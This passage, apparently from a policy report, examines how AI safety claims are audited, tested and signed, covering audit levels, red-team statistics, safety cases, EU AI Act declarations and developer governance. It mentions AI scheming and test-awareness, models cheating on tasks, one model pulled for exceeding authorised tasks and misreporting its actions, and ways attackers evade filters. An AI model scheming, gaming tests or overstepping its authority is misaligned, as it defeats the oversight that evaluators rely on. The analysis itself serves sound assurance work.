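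| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspection; unannounced visits; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word, and might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that M can reliably help with new cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that customers are using the model the auditor examined. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to catch lies. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment. An AAL-4 audit would have to convince even parties who expect cheating, such as rival governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

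The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. The 2027 dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1 and counted METR's 2025 sabotage review among the first examples. Three of the paper's authors work at METR. Most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, so their work fell short of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues also conceded that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

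One weakness of the scheme is that each level sets both how deeply the auditor looks and how much of the company the audit covers. AAL-3 covers all of the company's activities, so no auditor could give an AAL-3 opinion on M alone, even if a hospital buying M wanted one. Accountants can set the subject and the level separately. The paper argues for combining them because a thorough audit of one model can give false comfort about a company that runs many. That is a good argument for regulators but a weaker one for buyers.

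### What a scope statement must contain

Readers can allow for gaps in an audit only if the report discloses them. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the risks the auditor assessed, anything the auditor excluded, and the reason for each exclusion. The reason matters because an auditor may have lacked time or been refused access by the company, and Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. Under IAASB's standard, an auditor who could not examine something potentially material must either qualify the conclusion with an "except for" or decline to give a conclusion.

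For M, a reader would need at least:

- the version, filters, standing instructions and tools that the auditor examined, and whether customers get the same ones
- the dates of the work and of the latest events it covers
- the exact requirement, and who wrote it
- the auditor's access and level of assurance
- the risks, models and uses left out, including internal use, with the reason for each
- whether the public version omits anything that bears on the conclusion
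- the changes that would end the statement's validity

METR's report on the four companies opens with two of these: an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026, and a statement that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Scope is harder to work out from some company pages. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which security and privacy certificates apply to each product, but a blank cell can mean either "not in scope" or "not applicable". Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a page about its commercial products and directs users of its free and Pro plans to a different page.

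A cut-off date can matter as much as an excluded product. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. The commentator Zvi (2026) remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. The trust with authority to request an outside review had not requested one.

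## How much evidence a safety claim needs before anyone can sign it

M 1.0 blocks 97 of the 100 listed attempts, so it passes R, which requires 95. Its developer can truthfully sign a statement about those 100 attempts, but a hospital that buys M cares about attempts nobody has made yet. To make a claim about future attempts, the signer has to treat the list as a random sample of a larger population. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures in a sample as small as 100 are compatible with M letting through as many as 7.6% of all such attempts, so the signer can't be confident that M would block 95% of attempts in general.

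### The rule of three

Even if M blocks every attempt in a test, the result supports only a modest claim. Suppose each attempt has the same chance, p, of getting past M's safeguards, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances for the next. The chance that M blocks all n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

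If a system goes through n test attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 such attempts, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million attempts with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Even if the true failure rate were one in a million, there would be about ten failures if people made 10 million such attempts.

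*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight public sets of test prompts. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 59% |
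| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 99.95% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would get a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts more often than not. Kaur still doesn't consider such tests worthless. If a model fails either 1% of the time or half as often, a clean run on AdvBench favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. But the tests are weak on rare failures, which matter most for biological weapons. Kaur calculates that if 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean run can't even double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

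### Related attempts and real attackers

These bounds are too optimistic when the attempts resemble each other. Suppose M blocks all 3,000 attempts in a larger test, but the testers wrote them by wording 120 scenarios in 25 ways each. If M blocks one wording of a scenario, it will probably block the others, so each extra wording adds less information. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly. If the correlation were perfect, only the 120 scenarios would count and the bound would be 1 in 40.

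Kaur counts 100 attempts by an expert as one trial if the expert adjusts each attempt in light of the last. But one such trial can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, its failure to break M is nine times as likely if M is safe as if M is unsafe. If the team would break 85% of safe models instead, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely. To estimate how often it would break unsafe models, the team has to try its methods on a model it knows to be unsafe. Developers often build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never publish how often the attacks succeed on them.

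The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Some difference is expected, because most users are not attackers and a good list of attacks should look unlike ordinary traffic. A better comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection. Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random. Once someone finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and a failure that was one in a million in the test can become common. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

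### What the same limit meant for aircraft software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. The usual target for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended this target as reasonable. At that failure rate, one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

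The same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one copy to fail would take about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

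Extrapolating from bugs already fixed in one experimental program suggests that testing would still take far too long. The program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. Even odds on a billion hours would require watching it run for a billion hours without failing. If all eight systems that a company built with some method met their targets, the same reasoning gives the ninth only a 90% chance, far from near-certainty. They found that combining a good record with clean tests gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically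 more.

Complex software may still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were from long use of many copies, whereas a signer has to decide before release. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category, even though, according to the standard itself, such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation authorities rely heavily on rules for how developers build and check software, with stricter rules for more dangerous functions.

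### Arguing for safety

In a safety case, the developer states a claim, presents test results and other kinds of evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. A reviewer then looks for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. Companies use safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and have begun to use them for AI systems.

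For M, the top claim might be: "Over the next six months, M 1.0 will not give anyone the help they were missing to build a biological weapon." The developer argues that an attacker would need many harmful answers, so they would have to either get past the filter repeatedly without staff noticing or obtain a copy of M without the filter.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reviewer's attack |
|---|---|---|
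| The filter blocks nearly all harmful requests | 3,000 clean attempts, based on 120 scenarios | An attacker could split one harmful question into twenty innocent ones |
| Staff close an attacker's account before much gets through | Drills in which staff closed 19 of 20 accounts within an hour | An attacker could spread the work over fifty accounts |
| Nobody outside can obtain M without its filter | A security firm's failed attempt to steal the weights | The firm did not test whether an employee could copy them |

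A case like this gets around the rule of three only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the filter misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 and staff miss 1 in 100, multiplying the rates would then give 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean trials to show directly. Software engineers tried a similar approach by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one could work where another failed. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that makes one version fail is often hard for all of them. The innocent-looking questions in the table could fool both M's filter and its staff, which would leave the combined failure rate close to 1 in 1,000.

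In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that test results showed Gemini lacked the required abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the argument, as they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

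They disputed the premise about stealth by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had hidden anything in either case. Google DeepMind's claim concerned deliberate harm, but these accidents show that one approved change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts, so a model with the right access might not need much stealth.

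Barrett and colleagues judged the test results moderate evidence that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes release of a model whose workings nobody can inspect. They also praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument openly. It was unclear whether the company had used the document to decide on a release or meant it only as research, and Barrett and colleagues held it to the stricter standard of a release decision.

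A reviewer may find a doubt that nobody can remove. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts Google DeepMind's safety case to rely more on safeguards and less on the model's inability to do harm. Its list of defeaters (doubts that could undermine the case) includes the possibility that working with AI agents will change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The paper rates this doubt as serious and leaves it open, accepting that more evidence can't resolve it. Whoever signs such a case has to decide whether to accept the doubt, and readers need to know that the signer accepted it.

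### A signed case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably escaped during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

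BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case. According to the inquiry report, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft. It then gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team accepted the work and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of BAE's reports. Everyone involved tended to assume the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

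The Nimrod safety case had all the formal parts of a good process, including an outside adviser, but nobody seriously tried to prove it wrong. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials accepted the document during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, and that very few people at the aircraft's own base knew it existed. He called the result "paper safety", but he still considers safety cases invaluable. His inquiry recommended short, readable ones that concentrate on the worst hazards and draw on the people who fly and repair the aircraft. It also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety.

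The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator Britain created in 2010. The MAA's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now uses the Nimrod case as an example of what authors should avoid.

Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases written "in-house", meaning by the armed forces or their regulator, because outsourcing them to the manufacturer, BAE, had gone so badly. His advice doesn't support AI companies writing their own, because M's developer is in BAE's position. The developer still has to write much of the case, since nobody else knows M well enough, which makes it more important that the reviewer has the time and the motive to find faults.

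### Whether AI evaluation is ready for certificates

People who test AI models say their results show little about how the models behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says it is "very difficult" to learn much about other settings, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents. Still, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers evaluation results among the best evidence available. Mallen also sees fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a very long-term goal.

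Some of the weakness comes more from limited time and disclosure than from the science. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that independent work often takes at least 20. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

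These problems are a good reason to postpone certificates until measurement improves. A buyer who sees "certified" may stop asking questions, as the Ministry of Defence did. Brundage and colleagues want audits to begin now, but even they warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". During a delay, though, developers will keep releasing models, and buyers will have only the developers' own accounts to rely on.

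Alternatively, an auditor could sign a narrower claim after the 3,000 clean attempts: "Between 3 and 10 March we made 3,000 attempts in English, based on 120 scenarios, on M 1.0 with its filter on. M blocked all of them. After allowing for related wordings, we estimate that its failure rate on attempts of this kind is below about 1 in 300. We did not test new methods of attack or the security of the weights." Kaur favours statements of roughly this sort and points out that developers already hold most of the necessary figures. For catastrophic failures too rare to test, Kaur proposes that the developer state that clean results can't certify safety and say what other evidence it relies on.

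The narrow statement seems better than no statement. It also shows buyers how little evidence there is, which a developer's general assurance does not. The argument for waiting is much stronger when a law makes a certificate a condition of release, because officials and companies will then be under pressure to read "below 1 in 300 on attempts of this kind" as "safe". For a risk like biological weapons, 1 in 300 is far too high, and no feasible number of extra prompts could show that the rate is low enough.

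## The developer's own signature

Developers write most of the safety statements that AI laws call for. In the EU, the maker of a high-risk AI system will have to sign a declaration that the system complies with the law. California and New York make the largest frontier developers publish statements about catastrophic risk, but don't require any named person to sign them.

### The EU declaration of conformity

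The EU AI Act puts its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Suppose M's developer sells a version of M that ranks job applicants. Under Article 43 of the Act, the developer assesses this system itself, with no outsider involved, by a procedure called internal control. Annex VI of the Act lists three checks:

1. The developer verifies that its quality management system (its written routines for design, testing, data and records) meets the Act's requirements.
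2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the ranking system meets the rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

The Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before selling them. Internal control is the developer's review of the file it compiled from those tests, and it involves no new testing.

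If the file passes, the developer draws up an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the system and the company, list any official standards the company applied, and state that the system conforms to the Act. If the system handles personal data, as a system that ranks job applicants would, the declaration must also state that it complies with data protection law. The signatory signs and dates the declaration, giving their name, function and the party they sign for.

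The Act doesn't specify how senior the signatory must be, so a compliance manager could sign for the ranking system. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, requires the chief executive's signature. The declaration must also state that the company issues it under its "sole responsibility", so the signature mostly records who acted for the company.

The developer must keep the declaration up to date and retain it, along with the supporting file, for ten years after the system goes on the market. It also adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is only software, and enters the system in an EU database with a copy of the declaration. Most entries are public, but those for police and border systems are not. If a notified body (a private certifier) took part, its number follows the letters "CE", so a buyer can tell from the mark.

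One of the two ways a developer can avoid signing is to conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer must still register the system, and the original Act also required a short public summary of its reasons. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, removed the summary requirement. Outsiders can still see which exemption the developer relied on, but not why it thought the exemption applied.

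The other way is to leave the high-risk use to someone else. If an employer turned the general-purpose M into a ranker of applicants, the employer would legally become the "provider" and have to sign. M's developer would then have to supply documents, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from turning M into a high-risk system. In that case the employer would have to sign for a model it could barely examine, though it would also be using M against the developer's instructions.

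### Later dates and missing standards

As of December 2026, no developer has to sign a declaration under the Act. The duty was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. The manufacturer of such a product follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. If that law allows self-assessment for manufacturers that apply official standards, those who want to self-assess must also apply standards that cover the AI requirements.

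A system already on the market when the duty starts needs no declaration until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. M's developer could therefore start selling its ranking system in November 2027 and delay signing a declaration for as long as it could call each update minor.

Lawmakers postponed the duties partly so that companies would have technical standards before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards to turn such phrases into technical specifications. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the matching requirements of the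 Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) described a set of standards that was still incomplete and had missed its 2025 target.

However, the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the European Commission can issue its own "common specifications". If it doesn't, the person who signs for the ranking system will have to decide what counts as appropriate accuracy.

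### A trial of self-certification

Autischer and colleagues carried out a complete self-certification of a system that the Act classes as high-risk. The system uses a webcam to read emotions from visitors' faces in RIOT, an art installation where the plot of a film changes with the visitor's expression. In an earlier attempt, they had found faults they couldn't fix because the original software was no longer maintained. This time they rebuilt the software, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

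They took their criteria from a catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works as a long questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthiness. They covered two, reliability and fairness, but ran out of time for others that they had also rated as medium risk.

The first version of the model chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and it was right 54% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the documented figure looked tolerable. Further testing showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4 (about 1.39) for four options. The model was therefore assigning nearly equal probabilities to all four emotions. The training images were also mostly of white people and had no labels for race, age or sex that could be used to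 check for bias.

The group added images, generated demographic labels with software and built a larger network.

| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by race | no labels | from 62% (African-American) to nearly 70% (Caucasian) |
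| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | no labels | 45.6% |

They concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements on both aspects. The assessment helped them as engineers because it exposed faults that the accuracy figure did not show and gave them a reason to fix those faults.

The result is weaker evidence for an outsider. The required minimum accuracy was 60%, and the system fell well short of that for people aged 70 and over. The group recorded this as a known limitation, saying that they could find no more training images and that older people were not the installation's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art project, but a company assessing its own product could excuse a failure in the same way. The rise in confidence is also a mixed result. If 78.7% is the average over all answers, the improved model is overconfident by about ten points, whereas the first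 version was underconfident.

Autischer and colleagues don't claim that the exercise amounts to legal conformity. They note that the harmonised standards were unfinished and that the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor the procedure the Act prescribes. A real developer would also need a quality management system, formal technical documentation and monitoring after release. It would first have to check that the use was lawful, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons.

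Emotion recognition falls under the Act's biometric category, where a developer may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. Until those standards or specifications exist, the developer of a system like RIOT's will not be able to certify its own system.

### What frontier developers must state

General-purpose models such as M have no declaration of conformity of their own. The Act instead requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework and, for each model, a report to the EU's AI Office. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what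 conditions would undermine that conclusion. The Code also requires the company to assign responsibility for these risks among its board, managers and staff, but does not require any of them to sign the report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A blog post can therefore bind a developer almost as firmly as a formal declaration, but no executive has to vouch for it personally. New York's RAISE Act, which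 legislators amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027.

California had considered something much closer to Sarbanes-Oxley. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Legislators dropped an early draft's requirement that the certification be made under penalty of perjury. The final version would still have required the officer to assess the harms the model could cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The officer would also have had to describe how they verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed and the tests behind the statement.

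| Rule | What the developer states | Who receives it | Must a named person sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration (from December 2027) | The system conforms to the AI Act | Authorities on request; usually a public database | Yes, of any rank |
| EU Code of Practice | Why the model's remaining risk is acceptable | The AI Office | No |
| SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risk, and what it found for each new model | The public; the state's emergency office | No |
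| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | The public; a new state office | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | It complied, and how the signer checked | The state attorney general | Yes, the chief technology officer or above |

SB 1047 would have required signers to describe the checks they had made. This would have addressed a weakness of the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, which don't show what the officers did to learn the facts. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so. None of the rules now in force has an equivalent requirement.

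OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, meets the EU and California rules with a single document. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. The risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. For most areas, the company sorts models into three tiers of capability. OpenAI promises to withhold a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", and to write down why it accepts the risk and what could invalidate its reasoning.

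OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable through what it calls a holistic judgement of all the evidence. It is cautious in one respect, having sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. But it has no tiers yet for manipulation and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release, so it is hard to see what would support a pre-release statement that this risk is acceptable.

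The framework makes companies rather than individuals responsible for compliance: OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it doesn't have to update one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. At the pace of releases in 2026, that exception could apply often.

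### Who decides inside the company

The reliability of a company's signed statement depends on the process that produced it. OpenAI (2026) presents the new framework as an application of its older safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which remains the foundation. Under that policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The advisers work from two written reports, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. They can warn against a release but can't block it. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

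After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave some individuals the power to stop work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, asks for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The Chinese-language news report 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* sets out the procedure:

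- Someone else writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the safety argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply.
- Senior leaders review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. They include a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.
- The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety argument, and this counts in performance reviews.
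- Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company keeps a plan for pausing every affected run if a new finding invalidates it.

The dissent report is a good idea, because it gives someone the job that nobody did for the Nimrod. The vetoes are harder to judge. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi argues for adding the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the vetoes. Three executives who face the same commercial deadline may well make the same mistake.

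OpenAI is also still putting these guidelines into practice. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to releases. For later stages, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to consulting the group every time, or identify who makes the final decision.

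There is some evidence that internal review can stop a release. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it might have, since the previous Astra model was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later versions from the same base.

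Anthropic has come closer to naming who signs off. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in late 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on a model after reading reports on its capabilities and safeguards. Before release they shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. In 2026 Anthropic rebuilt the policy around regular risk reports, including those METR has reviewed. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical level of capability. The company releases the model only if the "appropriate governance function" finds the case adequate, but outsiders cannot tell from that phrase who approved it.

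OpenAI has also agreed to a narrower kind of signed statement. In November 2026 it gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. One of them, Apollo Research, tests models for deception. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

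## Self-attestation and laboratory certification in software security

From 2024 until January 2026, a company that sold software to the US government generally had to have an executive sign a statement about how it had developed the software. For cryptography, agencies have relied for decades on laboratory tests, and officials review the laboratories' work. Both arrangements have had to account for products that change after someone has vouched for them.

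### The form that executives signed

In 2020, investigators found that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Several federal agencies had installed the update. President Biden ordered stricter standards in May 2021. In *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, Young (2022), the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required agencies to obtain a "self-attestation", which ISO/IEC calls a declaration, from a product's producer before using the product. An agency could ask for an outside assessment instead if the product was critical enough.

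*Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) gave agencies three months after OMB approved a standard form to collect declarations for critical software, and six months for all other software. It exempted free products such as web browsers because agencies can't negotiate with their makers. It also made the producer of a finished product responsible for its third-party components.

The *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, required a company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, to sign. The signer attested that the company "presently makes consistent use" of listed practices, such as separating the computers that build the software, requiring more than a password to access them, and checking for vulnerabilities before each release. The signer did not attest that the software was secure,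 and a company could follow every practice and still ship a serious flaw.

The wording also limited what signers committed to. They attested "to the best of my knowledge", promised a "good-faith effort" to keep their sources of code trustworthy, and tracked the origin of components "to the greatest extent feasible". Similar language helped the insurer's officers in the Second Circuit. However, providing wilfully false information could be a federal crime, as stated on the form's first page.

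One signed attestation could cover a whole company. It also stayed binding for future versions of a named product until the producer told agencies that its practices no longer conformed, so an executive could sign once for software that changed every day. A producer that couldn't sign could list the practices it lacked, explain how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan for adopting them. The agency then had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the product.

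CISA estimated the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete. That seems short for a statement about an entire company's engineering, and suggests officials expected signers to rely on what their staff already knew.

### What became of the mandate

In January 2025, President Biden ordered CISA to verify that every attestation form was complete, with supporting documents, and encouraged the National Cyber Director to refer failures to the Attorney General. President Trump removed these provisions that June, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

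OMB then dropped the mandate. On 23 January, Vought (2026) rescinded both of Young's memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still have their own policies for checking software, and they may keep using the form.

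It is fair to call the form "unproven", though the government left little opportunity to test it. Nobody published a comparison of security failures before and after the mandate, and the plan for central checks lasted five months. Whether the form was "burdensome" is harder to assess. It was cheap to complete, but the practices it covers are expensive for companies that don't already follow them, and the rule was meant to make companies pay for those practices.

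### Settlements over false statements

The better evidence about false declarations comes from contracts with older security clauses. Defence contractors that hold sensitive information must follow a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, and report a score from −203 to 110 for how fully they do so. A contractor that knowingly bills the government while breaking such terms can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. Private citizens can bring the suit on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

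MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, is the clearest example because it admitted the facts. It reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company the true score was −142. MORSECORP left the old score in place until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The whistleblower received $851,000.

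Most other companies settled without a finding against them. Two law firm notes, Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026), describe many of the cases.

| Company | Settlement | What the government alleged | How the case began |
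|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million, November 2026 | Missing controls, plans and scores; unsuitable cloud storage | Former security director |
| Health Net and Centene | $11.25 million, February 2025 | False certification of compliance; missed vulnerability scans | Government |
| Illumina | $9.8 million, July 2025 | False claims that its gene sequencers' software met security standards | Former director at the company |
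| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | No security plan and missing controls on a development system | Whistleblower |
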